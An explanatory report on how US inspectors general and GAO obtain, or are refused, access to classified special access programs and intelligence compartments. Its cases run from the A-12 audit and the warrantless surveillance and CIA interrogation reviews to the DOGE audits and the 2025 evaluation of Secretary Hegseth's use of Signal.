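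A smaller incident gave the IG her best evidence against the SAP rules themselves. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth. Before leaving, they had to give the contractor their meeting notes so that it could check them for classified information and send them on. The contractor lost one set and then decided that those notes contained nothing classified. The IG accepted that the procedure appeared to follow the regulations but questioned any rule that let a contractor control the notes of the officials overseeing it. She recommended that Cheney address the oversight of SAPs in general.

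The IG, Susan Crawford, testified to Aspin's committee on December 10, 1990, and Betti resigned within days. Abba (2026), who was the department's senior analyst for contract performance at the time, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the IG's finding "sealed" Betti's fate. On January 4 the IG's team recommended terminating the contract for default, and the Navy did so three days later. The IG described this recommendation as one of several inputs to the decision. By the time of the termination, Pentagon cost analysts expected development to cost $10.6 billion, including the government's own expenses.

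Both armed services committees blamed the wider special access system. The Senate committee cited the A-12 as a failure of internal management and complained that the department had refused "access necessary for proper oversight", in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in *Nuclear Rocket Redux*. The House committee concluded in 1991 that special access classification was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support" (Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

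### Other audits of the early 1990s

The IG's office audited one highly classified program in 1990, seven in 1991, and five in the first eight months of 1992. These figures come from an *Aerospace Daily* article that Stan (1993) copied to an internet newsgroup in *News to be posted to sci.military*. The article gave the number of programs as 15 to 18, presumably because some audits covered more than one. A Pentagon official attributed the increase to the office's own initiative, requests from Congress and the Secretary's office, and hotline complaints. GAO's *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased* confirms the general trend, both in the IG's office and among the military services' own auditors.

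The full reports were mostly secret, but the Pentagon published short summaries. Those on SAPs included the following:

| Program | What the IG found |
| --- | --- |
| Island Sun, a system managed by the Joint Staff | Spending reached almost triple the planned amount. Managers used research money mostly for other purposes and left the system out of the department's program for assessing fraud, waste and mismanagement. |
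| An Army submunition (a small weapon released by a larger one) | The program office made major changes without approval. The changes would have made the weapon duplicate another SAP that already had approval and funding. |
| Several Navy SAPs | Two lacked appropriate cost estimates. Costs had probably grown enough for the Navy to have to manage them as major acquisitions. |
| An unnamed Army SAP | The Army did not always give the Pentagon's acquisition chief complete information, and was no longer developing an affordable system. The Army's program ended during the audit. |

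The submunition case is a good argument for giving auditors access to more than one program. An auditor read in only to the Army's program could have found the unapproved changes but might never have known that another SAP was doing the same job.

*Aerospace Daily* concluded that classified programs were poorly run. The summaries support this for the programs audited, and only one audit, a follow-up on an Army program, found that management had improved. But the IG chose what to examine partly in response to complaints and requests from worried officials, so these programs were probably worse than average, and their failure rate may not apply to SAPs that nobody complained about.

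### Reviews of SAP security

The IG has also examined whether SAPs protect their secrets properly. *Special Access Program Security Issues*, issued by the DoD Inspector General on March 11, 1998, covered how programs applied the special security rules for contractors and their use of standardized paperwork, access requests and protective markings. These practices affect auditors as well as engineers. If every program has its own access form, an auditor comparing ten programs has to learn ten procedures.

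A complaint to the Defense Hotline led to another security audit the following year, concerning the use of SAP procedures on two Air Force programs, Big Safari and Senior Year. The DoD Inspector General's *Allegations Relating to the Security Controls on Two Air Force Programs* (1999) contained no findings or recommendations.

The SAP central office, which can keep the IG's auditors out of a program, sometimes asks for their help. At its request, the DoD Inspector General (2017) audited the Field Detachment of the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits classified contracts, and found that the unit was not complying with department directives. The IG also checks other auditors' SAP work. Its *Consolidated Listing of Reports* includes a 2011 quality review of the Naval Audit Service's SAP audits.

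The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* (2019) gives the most detailed public description of recent SAP fieldwork. The Defense Security Service normally inspected contractors that held classified material. For some SAPs, however, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approved a "carve-out", which transferred the inspections to another part of the department. The IG wanted to know whether these inspections were protecting contractors' facilities, information and technology.

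GAO's *Information Security* (1986) had already called for the department to inspect SAP contracts after GAO found that Lockheed had a poor system for controlling SAP documents. Even so, the 2019 report noted that SAP industrial security had received no coverage in the previous five years.

From October 2017 to December 2018, the IG's evaluators visited the SAP central office, the Air Force's investigative service, the Defense Security Service, and selected contractors. They used the department's inspection checklist to assess how contractors tracked Top Secret material, trained and vetted staff, and secured their buildings and computers. They also read program briefings and personnel security records. They skipped the checklist's "special emphasis" items for lack of time. Their sample was not statistical, so they could not use it to estimate how many contractors broke the rules.

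The evaluators had substantial access to security arrangements, but they did not set out to learn whether the contractors' secret technology worked or was worth its cost. Their findings about the inspections remain classified. The IG's office initially published only the title, and The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* reports that a Freedom of Information Act request produced nine redacted pages, which describe the method.

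### ICON and unidentified anomalous phenomena

The IG's office also announced an evaluation of the Industry Connections Initiative (ICON) in a June 21 memo, Dille reported for the technology news site MeriTalk. The evaluators were to determine whether staff of the SAP chief information officer, whose office runs information technology for SAPs, had followed the rules when awarding contracts to and making agreements with six defense contractors. The announcement shows that the IG considered SAP contracting open to the same questions as any other contracting. It did not give a reason for the evaluation, and it is not evidence that anyone broke the rules.

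The IG evaluated how the department handled reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for what most people call UFOs. In an unclassified summary released in January 2024, the IG's office concluded that the department lacked a comprehensive, coordinated approach to them. The evaluation did not address claims that a hidden program keeps recovered alien craft, and it neither supports nor refutes them, because the department's reporting procedures could have serious faults whether or not such a program existed.

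The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes an IG investigation into whether officials had moved to revoke someone's eligibility for classified information in retaliation for protected disclosures. The IG concluded that the disclosures were not a contributing factor and that the final decision would have been the same without them. The finding concerns the officials' reasons and does not establish whether the disclosures were true.

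### What the public record leaves out

These cases show that the IG's staff can get access to SAPs and that their criticism can have serious consequences, but not how often the staff get access. Counting published audits would make access look easier than it is, because the public can usually learn at least an audit's title but may never learn of a refused request.

Even a report's title may not reveal whether it concerns a SAP. The DoD Inspector General lists one report from March 1993 only as "CLASSIFIED REPORT" and another as *Audit of a Classified Program* (2011). The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls Over the DoD's Defense Regional Clocks* (2026), issued in September, has a more informative title but no redacted version, and nothing public identifies it as SAP work. A lack of recent reports with "special access program" in the title would therefore be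 weak evidence that the IG had stopped auditing SAPs.

The number of programs that inspectors never examined is even harder to estimate. In the late 1980s, the Air Force and Navy did not routinely tell even the Pentagon official responsible for reviewing SAP security when they started or ended acquisition SAPs, according to a GAO report also titled *Special Access Programs*. The department now has a central office that could compare its list of SAPs with the IG's list of audits and publish the share of programs audited in the past five years without naming any of them.

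## How inspectors reach compartmented intelligence

The CIA and the intelligence community as a whole each have an IG with its own statute, which Congress wrote with secret work in mind. These IGs work inside the organizations that run many of the compartments, so they should get access more easily than a Defense Department auditor who has to find a sponsor. Access is harder when several agencies share a program or when the White House decides who may know about it.

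### The statutes for the CIA and the intelligence community

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives the CIA's IG "direct access to all records" relating to the CIA's programs and operations. The IG may also question any employee of the CIA or its contractors whose testimony is needed for the IG's work. Employees and contractors who fail to cooperate risk losing their jobs or contracts.

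Congress created the second office in 2010, inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives the office's IG direct access to records about programs within the Director's responsibility and authority. This IG can question employees of every intelligence agency. The IG can also inspect any of those agencies and enter its premises, after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own IG.

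| | CIA's IG | Intelligence community's IG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against refusing access because of compartmentation alone | None | Yes |
| Who can stop the IG's work | CIA director | Director of National Intelligence |
| What that official can stop | An audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | An investigation, inspection, audit or review |
| Finding needed | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | Same |
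| Report to Congress | The director's reasons, to the intelligence committees within seven days | Same |
| Records of other federal agencies | The IG may ask; the agency must help as far as practicable and as its own rules allow | Same, but the Director must first agree to the request |

Both directors have to meet a somewhat stricter test than the Secretary of Defense, who does not have to find that "vital" interests are involved. They also have less time to explain their decisions to Congress, which may wait 60 days for the Secretary's reasons. However, a director can withhold the statement of reasons from the IG to the extent necessary to protect intelligence sources and methods. The IG may then have to send Congress comments on reasons the IG has not read.

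Neither statute mentions a power to bar an IG from a single record while the inquiry continues, which the 2016 Act gives certain department heads. Under a literal reading, a CIA director can withhold one file only by stopping the inquiry for which the IG needs it.

Each IG must also certify the state of its access in a report every six months. The intelligence community's IG certifies "whether or not" access has been full and direct, but the CIA's IG must certify "that" it has been, which leaves no obvious way to report that it hasn't.

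### What the compartmentation rule covers

The rule on compartments applies only to the intelligence community's IG. It provides that the level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself, provide a sufficient rationale for denying" that IG access to relevant material. Under this rule, an official may not deny the IG access solely because the IG is not on an access list.

The words "in and of itself" still let an official cite compartmentation along with another reason to deny access, such as danger to a particular foreign source. The rule covers only material about programs within the Director's authority, so officials can also dispute which programs those are. It does not require anyone to brief the IG's staff or set a deadline for doing so. The IG hires those staff and must ensure that they have suitable clearances, but has no final say over security decisions that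 belong to other offices.

The rule's absence from the CIA statute is weak evidence that compartmentation is a good reason to refuse the CIA's IG, because Congress gave that IG access to "all" records about two decades before it wrote the rule for the other office. The CIA director also has an express power to stop an inquiry, and would hardly need it if any compartment's manager could refuse the IG.

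Both statutes lack the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which the 2016 Act added for other IGs. The Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) 2015 reasoning about grand jury and wiretap records could therefore still apply to these two IGs when intelligence files contain such records.

### The Defense Department's intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. So do the National Reconnaissance Office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each has its own IG under the general IG statute. The 2016 Act's protection against secrecy laws therefore applies to these IGs, but the compartmentation rule does not. Since a 2014 change in the law, the President has appointed the IGs of the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office.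 The heads of the other two agencies appoint their own IGs.

The Defense Department's IG can also examine these agencies, and Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets their employees report urgent concerns to that IG. A single NSA program can therefore fall under three IGs: the agency's, the department's and the intelligence community's. The statute requires the intelligence community's IG and the agency's IG to settle quickly who will do the work. They can ask for help from a forum of all the IGs who oversee intelligence agencies. If that fails, they refer the question to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department.

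An overlap like this can add protection, but it also lets one office pass a problem to another. In December 2005, 39 members of Congress asked the Defense Department's IG to review the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The IG's office faxed their letter to the NSA's IG in January. The department's acting IG told Representative Zoe Lofgren that the NSA's IG was "already actively reviewing aspects of that program", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006). Passing the request on was a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but at the time the NSA's director chose the NSA's IG.

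### When one program spans several agencies

Suppose the CIA recruits a technician at a foreign telephone company, the NSA collects calls through equipment he installs, and the FBI follows up the leads. An auditor in the NSA IG's office wants to know whether the calls are worth what the operation costs. She has a right to the NSA's collection records, but the records of payments to the technician are in the CIA's files and the results of the leads are in the FBI's. She has to request those under the weaker rule for other agencies' records. Auditors at the CIA and the Justice Department have the same problem with the NSA's records, so each office can audit its own part, but perhaps none can compare the operation's cost with its results.

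The auditor may be unable to open the NSA's records if the operation is in a compartment that the CIA controls. The CIA decides who joins that compartment's access list, perhaps separately for each layer of the program. The NSA's IG would then have a legal right to files on the NSA's own computers, but the IG's staff could read them only with the CIA's approval.

The intelligence community's inspector general (IG) is best placed to examine the whole operation, because the IG can inspect each intelligence agency involved. But the Director of National Intelligence has to agree before the IG asks other agencies for information. The White House is not an intelligence agency, so the IG has no clear right to its papers.

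An IG can also be denied access after the owner of a compartment has agreed to it. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security refused to give its own IG, Joseph Cuffari, the final briefings. The compartmentation rule would have given him a good argument against the refusal, but it does not cover his office. He belongs to the IGs' forum because he oversees an intelligence office, and the forum may discuss access problems, but it has no authority over IGs or agencies. The procedure for escalating disputes covers only disputes about which IG should do the work. Even if it covered access, one of the two officials deciding would be the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department was refusing the briefings.

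### Who knew about the warrantless surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without a court order. The program, which also included other activities, ran until January 17, 2007. In 2009, the inspectors general of the NSA, the CIA, the Defense and Justice Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reconstructed its history.

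Most of the dates below come from the Inspectors General's *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (2009), which contains a timeline by the NSA's IG, and from their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The figure for June 2002 comes from a leaked report by the NSA's IG that EFF, a digital rights group, has quoted.

| Date | Who gained access |
| --- | --- |
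| October 4, 2001 | Attorney General John Ashcroft, on the day he approved the program's legality |
| Soon afterward | 80 to 90 people whom NSA director Michael Hayden gathered in a conference room |
| October 25, 2001 | The leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees |
| January 31, 2002 | The presiding judge of the court that approves intelligence surveillance |
| By June 2002 | More than 500 people in all |
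| August 13, 2002 | The NSA's IG |
| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers with responsibility for terrorism prosecutions |

The NSA's IG therefore waited more than ten months to be briefed. The IG's office wrote, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, that it could not determine the exact reasons. The NSA's general counsel said the President would not allow an earlier briefing. Hayden did not remember specifically, but thought it had not been appropriate to brief the IG while nobody knew how long the program would last. That might justify a few weeks' delay, but it became less convincing each time the President renewed the program. Another suggested reason was that the White House did not want to brief an acting IG, but emptywheel pointed out that this does not explain the last four months, because Joel Brenner became IG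 in April.

The date is less exact for the Justice Department's IG, Glenn Fine, whose office probably gained access only after the program became public. The Inspectors General reported that only three Justice officials outside the FBI had access between October 2001 and May 2003: Ashcroft, OLC lawyer John Yoo, and James Baker, who handled intelligence surveillance applications. Fine's office therefore had no access in that period. In November 2006, almost a year after *The New York Times* revealed the program, Fine announced a review of the department's part in it.

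### What the NSA's inspector could and could not see

Once Brenner had access, he advised Hayden in December 2002 to put in writing who was authorized to run the program, and Hayden issued the first such letter in March 2003. Brenner's office issued twelve reports on the program and related activities between February 2003 and June 2008. In 2005 it found that the largely manual process for starting and stopping surveillance of telephone numbers and Internet addresses was unreliable. Some numbers stayed under surveillance after analysts had ordered it stopped, and another was put under surveillance because of a typing error. Managers corrected the errors and began comparing the approved list with the numbers actually under surveillance.

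The office also found evidence in the NSA's favor. In 2006 it examined a random sample of domestic targets and found that all met the President's criteria. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that the NSA could link at least 95 percent of all such targets to al-Qaeda, its associates or international terrorist threats inside the United States. In 2009 it reported no evidence of intentional misuse. Outsiders might have doubted a similar assurance from the program's managers.

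However, the NSA IG's access to the program did not include access to its legal basis. He could check whether analysts followed the President's order, but he had to ask the White House for the Justice Department's legal opinions on the program. On December 8, 2003, a week after announcing a review, Brenner asked the Vice President's counsel for the opinions. The counsel told him the request should come from Hayden. The next day Brenner wrote to Hayden, asking him to seek permission for the IG and the NSA's general counsel to obtain or view the legal justification.

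Executive orders required intelligence agencies to report possibly unlawful activities to the President through the Intelligence Oversight Board, a presidential advisory panel. NSA officials knew that the board's members did not have access to the program, so they sent reports of violations through the President's counsel instead. The IG's office approved or drafted all 14 of these reports. But the counsel also helped keep the program going by certifying its legality in March 2004, after the Justice Department would not.

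To deal with the division among agencies, Congress in July 2008 ordered the IG of every intelligence agency that had participated in the program to review it within a year. The five offices interviewed about 200 people and combined their results, but Yoo, Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and two senior White House officials declined or did not answer interview requests. The NSA's IG asked the White House for records of its meetings with NSA staff and received no response before the report came out. The IG of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that the office's oversight staff had not received timely access while the program was running.

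### How denied clearances stopped an inquiry in 2006

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), its internal misconduct unit, did not get as far as the IGs. On January 9, 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and three colleagues asked it to investigate how the department's lawyers had approved the surveillance. OPR opened an inquiry and requested clearances for the program. It learned on May 9 that its request had failed, and told Hinchey the next day that it had closed the investigation because it could not make meaningful progress.

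President Bush made the decision himself, his spokesman Tony Snow confirmed. Snow argued that OPR was "not the proper venue" and that a legal review already took place every 45 days, according to CBS News. When the House Judiciary Committee majority rejected Hinchey's request for documents about the refusal, it similarly argued that a clearance does not entitle anyone to information without a need to know, and that OPR investigates professional misconduct, not the constitutionality of a Defense Department program.

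The point about clearances is correct, but the point about OPR's role does not fit its investigation, which was meant to examine how Justice Department lawyers had behaved. The majority's own report quoted a description of OPR's jurisdiction that includes lawyers' authority to "provide legal advice". A National Journal article, excerpted in beSpacific's *DOJ Investigation into Domestic Surveillance Program Blocked On Security Grounds*, reported that the investigators were seeking only papers that the department already held. Snow's reference to regular legal reviews also adds little, because the lawyers who conducted those reviews were the people under investigation.

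Concern about the number of people with access is also a poor explanation for denying OPR clearances. OPR's head, Marshall Jarrett, noted that others had received clearances in the meantime, including people investigating the leak to the *Times* and lawyers defending the program in court. Five private citizens on a civil liberties board had also received them. According to Salon (2007), which cited a Justice Department letter to Congress, this was the first time anyone had denied OPR clearances.

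OPR had been refused clearances but received them in November 2007, after Michael Mukasey replaced Alberto Gonzales as Attorney General. By July 2009 it was reviewing whether lawyers had violated professional standards in writing the first legal memos. OPR had no stronger legal claim to access than before, which suggests that its access depended mainly on who was in charge.

### The CIA's detention and interrogation program

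The CIA's IG, John Helgerson, had a statutory right to the agency's records when the CIA began holding and interrogating terrorism suspects abroad, but this right was of little use until he knew about the program. The CIA had held Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner, since March 2002, and its interrogators waterboarded him that August. According to the special review that Helgerson's office completed in May 2004, the head of the CIA's clandestine service told the office about the program in November 2002, the same month that another prisoner, Gul Rahman, died at a CIA site in Afghanistan.

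In January 2003 the same official reported allegations that CIA personnel had used unauthorized techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the IG to investigate. Some employees had separately told the office they were worried about human rights violations. Helgerson's office then began a review of the whole program.

The office got much better access than Brenner had at the NSA. CIA units gave it more than 38,000 pages of documents, and its staff conducted over 100 interviews and visited interrogation sites. They also reviewed 92 videotapes and used them, along with logs and cables, to count 83 applications of the waterboard to Abu Zubaydah. They found that some tapes were blank and that 21 hours, including two waterboard sessions, were missing. Unlike Brenner, they also had the Justice Department's legal opinion. They compared it with the evidence and found that interrogators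 had not used the waterboard as the opinion described.

In response, Tenet suspended the harsh techniques in June 2004 while officials reviewed their legality, but the agency later resumed using some of them. In November 2005 the head of the clandestine service had the tapes destroyed, which left the IG's review as one of the few independent accounts of what was on them. In 2007 Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into the IG's own office after complaints about its fairness. Such complaints deserve an answer, because an IG's staff can be unfair. But an inquiry ordered by the official the IG oversees could also discourage future critical reports.

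### Were the small access lists worth it?

There are good reasons to keep access lists small. A surveillance program loses much of its value if its targets learn how it works, and exposing a foreign source can cost that person's life. Anyone on a list could leak the information. The surveillance program leaked in 2005, by which time far more than 500 people had probably had access to it.

This is a good reason to limit the number of people with access, but not to exclude the IG. Including the NSA's IG in June 2002 would have added one name to a list of more than 500. An IG needs staff, which adds to the risk, but the White House could have admitted only the IG and one or two named assistants at first.

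The short list also harmed the surveillance program. CIA officers told their IG that too few working-level staff had access to make full use of it. The Justice Department's IG found that the limits had prevented an adequate legal review. Yoo was the only OLC lawyer with access until May 2003, and even his supervisor did not know about the work. His memos left out a leading Supreme Court case on presidential power and misdescribed some of the program's activities. When other lawyers gained access, they found serious problems within months. The resulting dispute with the White House nearly led several senior Justice Department and FBI officials to resign in March 2004.

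An earlier briefing for the NSA's IG might not have prevented that dispute. Brenner did not ask for the legal opinions until 16 months after he gained access, and officials did not provide them when he asked. Giving more Justice Department lawyers access would probably have helped more. The main harm from the delay at the NSA was that analysts used their new powers for ten months without an independent check. The later findings suggest that deliberate abuse was not common.

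The delay at the CIA was shorter but probably did more harm. If the IG had known about the program in the summer of 2002, his staff could have compared the interrogators' plans with the legal opinion before or soon after the first waterboarding. They might also have asked who was supervising the site where Rahman died. Nobody can know whether managers would have listened, but by November the IG could only investigate what had already happened.

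## What happens when access is refused

An IG who cannot get a record can press for it in several ways, but none leads to a court order against the agency. Each depends on someone else acting, usually the agency head or Congress.

### Appeals, reports and publicity

Reporting a refusal to the agency head can work well when a subordinate is blocking access, as at the Justice Department after 2010. It is less likely to work when the agency head is under review, because the head then has a personal reason to deny access.

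An IG can escalate a refusal by sending the agency head a "seven-day letter" reporting a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem. Federal law requires the head to send the report to Congress within seven days, with any comments. In October 2019 the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency used one to complain that the administrator's chief of staff would not fully cooperate with an audit and an investigation.

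Congress has much stronger tools than an IG. It can subpoena officials, hold up nominations and cut budgets. But to use them, a committee's majority has to want the confrontation, and its members have to know what the dispute is about. If it concerns a waived SAP, the few members with access could not tell their colleagues why they wanted to cut the program's funding.

An IG can publish a report that lists what the agency withheld, and officials may hand over records to avoid appearing in it. But an IG cannot publish such a report about an unacknowledged program without disclosing that the program exists.

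### Subpoenas and spending conditions

IGs can subpoena only people and organizations outside the federal government, and most can demand only documents. The Defense Department's IG can also subpoena testimony, but not from federal employees such as a current program manager. It could probably subpoena a program manager who has retired.

An IG may be able to get around an agency's refusal by subpoenaing a contractor, since a company that builds a secret drone, for example, keeps its own invoices and test reports. But the IG's staff must still be eligible to read those records, and the Secretary of Defense's prohibition power also covers subpoenas.

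Spending conditions, such as the riders Congress passed in 2014 and 2015, give officials a personal reason to comply, because a knowing violation can lead to prosecution. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and in 2015 it was the agency withholding the records. The conditions also expire with the appropriation.

### Why an IG cannot sue

Under current law, an IG almost certainly cannot sue its own agency for records. The IG statute does not authorize such a suit. Another statute reserves litigation by federal officers to the Justice Department unless Congress provides otherwise, so the IG would need lawyers from the department that normally defends the agency.

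A judge might also refuse to hear the case, on the ground that two officials who answer to the same President have no dispute for a court to settle. This obstacle is less certain than the others, because in 1974 the Supreme Court let the Watergate special prosecutor pursue President Nixon's tapes even though both men belonged to the executive branch. However, a regulation had expressly given that prosecutor the power to contest claims of privilege in court, and IGs have no comparable authority for agency records.

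### GAO's power to sue

Unlike an IG, GAO can sue for records under title 31 of the U.S. Code. It first writes to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond. If the agency does not provide the record, GAO can report the refusal to the President, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may ask the federal district court in Washington to order the agency to produce the record.

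GAO may not sue in three situations:

- The record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- A statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO.
- The President or the OMB director certifies that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement could cover the record, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to impair government operations substantially.

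The intelligence exception does not cover every SAP. A program that develops an aircraft is not necessarily an intelligence activity, so GAO could in principle sue for its cost records, which the Defense Department's own IG could not do. GAO's position is much weaker in the intelligence agencies. In a 2011 directive, the Director of National Intelligence told them to cooperate with GAO in general, but usually not to give it information for reviews of core intelligence work such as collection operations and analysis.

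Even outside intelligence, GAO's power to sue for records is less useful than it looks. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. Judge John Bates dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had not suffered the concrete injury that federal courts require, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress amended the law to confirm that GAO may go to court for the records it needs. The amendment settles what Congress intended, but Bates based his ruling on the Constitution, so a statute may not be enough to overcome it.

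### The DOGE reviews

GAO's recent trouble getting unclassified records shows how far agencies can go in resisting an auditor that has the power to sue. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, to modernize federal technology. The order directed agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and systems. GAO did not get the same access when it tried to find out whether agencies had protected their data while carrying out the order.

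GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29, 2026 after an 18-month audit, gives results for six agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Education Department supplied incomplete information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with GAO. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

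GAO therefore could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to the agencies' systems or whether its staff had followed security rules. As a result, nobody outside the agencies can say whether anyone misused data.

GAO had the same problem a month earlier with a report on DOGE's staff. It asked 25 agencies about people who might have served there, and 10 sent nothing or replied too late, MeriTalk reported. Nine agencies supplied records on 64 people, which showed that 49 had completed ethics training and 18 had completed records management training. GAO also identified 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office of the President, but that office's records were incomplete, and GAO could not determine overall compliance.

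The Daily Herald reported that by May 2026 some agencies had not answered GAO's requests about DOGE, some had been slow to share records, and others had said they believed they lacked authority to respond. The newspaper also noted that OMB director Russell Vought had questioned whether GAO should exist. Vought is one of the two people who can block a GAO lawsuit by issuing a certificate.

The refusals also create a bad incentive. In April GAO had enough evidence to find that the Treasury Department had given a DOGE employee access to the government's payment systems without following its own security rules. The agencies that withheld their records received an embarrassing report, but no specific finding that they had broken a rule.

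### The review of Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal

On March 15, 2025, about two hours before US forces began striking Houthi targets in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the launch and strike times in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat's 19 members included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the National Security Advisor had added by mistake. The chair and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department's IG to investigate.

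The evaluation that the DoD OIG (2025) completed on December 2 is unusually open about what the department supplied and refused:

| What the IG's office sought | What it received |
| --- | --- |
| The military commander's e-mails about the strikes | Four e-mails marked Secret |
| Interviews with staff | Sworn interviews with 10 current and former officials |
| An interview with Hegseth | He declined, but sent a written statement on July 25 |
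| Hegseth's Signal messages from around March 15 | Screenshots taken on March 27, after the app had automatically deleted the strike details |
| Access to Hegseth's personal phone | Refused |
| A fuller version of the chat that White House lawyers had e-mailed to the department | Refused, because the department had not created it |

The evaluators used the transcript published by *The Atlantic* for the information they lacked. They compared it with the commander's first e-mail and found that Hegseth's message repeated some of the same operational details, including the phrase "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security). Hegseth confirmed in his statement that he had sent the message.

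This was enough to support several firm conclusions. Hegseth had broken a department rule against using a personal device and an unapproved app for nonpublic information. He and his office had failed to preserve the messages as federal law requires. He had also put the mission and US pilots at risk by sending strike times over an unsecured network, although no harm followed.

The evaluators did not conclude that Hegseth had disclosed classified information unlawfully. A Secretary of Defense can declassify the department's information, and Hegseth wrote that he had shared only details that were unclassified or that he could safely declassify. An official at the command that ran the strikes knew of no request to declassify the details. Without an interview, the evaluators had only Hegseth's written account of his reasoning and could not ask him when he made the decision or whether he had considered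 the risk.

One official said that Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a second chat, "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the department. The evaluators asked for those messages and for the phone but received neither, so they could not verify the claim. They also could not tell whether a system that let Hegseth use his personal phone from inside his secure office had met security rules, because officials had removed the system by late April.

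The refusal concerning the White House version of the chat has the weakest legal support, because the IG's right of access covers records "available" to the department, whoever created them, and the department had this one. Hegseth had a better argument about the phone because it was his own property, and an IG's right to agency records does not clearly extend to searching a private device, even one that contains official messages. As for the interview, IGs cannot compel a federal employee to testify. A Secretary can order subordinates to cooperate, but only the President can order a Secretary to do so.

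An IG ordinarily reports refusals to the agency head, but that remedy was useless here because the agency head was Hegseth. Publicity helped more, though the department could respond with its own public statements. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration". Defense One (2025) contrasted that description with the finding that Hegseth had broken the rule.

The office was also lucky in a way that an inspector of a secret program could hardly expect. The National Security Advisor had added a journalist to the group chat. Otherwise, the evaluators would probably have had no record of the strike message and might never have known to ask for one.

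The office made no recommendation about Hegseth himself because it considered his conduct one instance of a wider problem. A companion report from the DoD OIG (2025) summarized seven earlier reports on related issues and recommended better training for senior officials. This response seems mild, given that Hegseth knew enough about secure communications to have them in his home.

### New deadlines for complaints

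Hegseth changed the rules for military IGs on September 30, 2025, while the Signal evaluation was still in progress. His memo, the Department of War's *IG Oversight and Reform* (2025), tells the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries to work with the department's IG on new procedures for administrative investigations. It does not change any IG's right to records. Its main effect is on which complaints become investigations:

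- Staff must assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days and then either close it or open an investigation.
- Complaints made more than a year after the event count as not credible unless they come with compelling new evidence.
- The subject of a complaint, the subject's commander and the complainant receive written updates every 14 days.
- Staff must track people who file repeated complaints without credible evidence.

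Hegseth said the existing process had been "weaponized", putting "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). The concern behind this is reasonable, since a long investigation can delay the promotion of an officer who did nothing wrong. The memo also applies many of its rules only "as permitted by law" and calls for protecting whistleblowers' rights.

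Critics expect Hegseth's changes to discourage complaints. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) quotes Andrew Bakaj, a lawyer who used to work in the department IG's office, who argued that the speech announcing them had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward". The House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* objected that the memo does not specify who makes the credibility assessment.

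The memo makes no separate provision for SAPs, and its seven-day deadline could be a serious obstacle for a complaint about one. If nobody handling the complaint is already in the program, the office is unlikely to get someone read in that quickly. It would then have to open an investigation before seeing any evidence from inside the program, or close the complaint for lack of that evidence. The one-year limit is also awkward for programs whose problems can stay hidden much longer.

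### Dismissals, funding and staff

Inspector general staff have to request a record, notice that part of it is missing, and spend months arguing for the rest. There have been fewer staff to do this since January 2025.

President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs in his first week back in office, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. The dismissal e-mails cited "changing priorities", and Trump told reporters that such removals were "a very common thing to do". *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) puts the total at nearly 20 by June 2026. Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes agreed that Trump had ignored the requirement to notify Congress, but she did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. She did not resolve the constitutional argument over removal protection.

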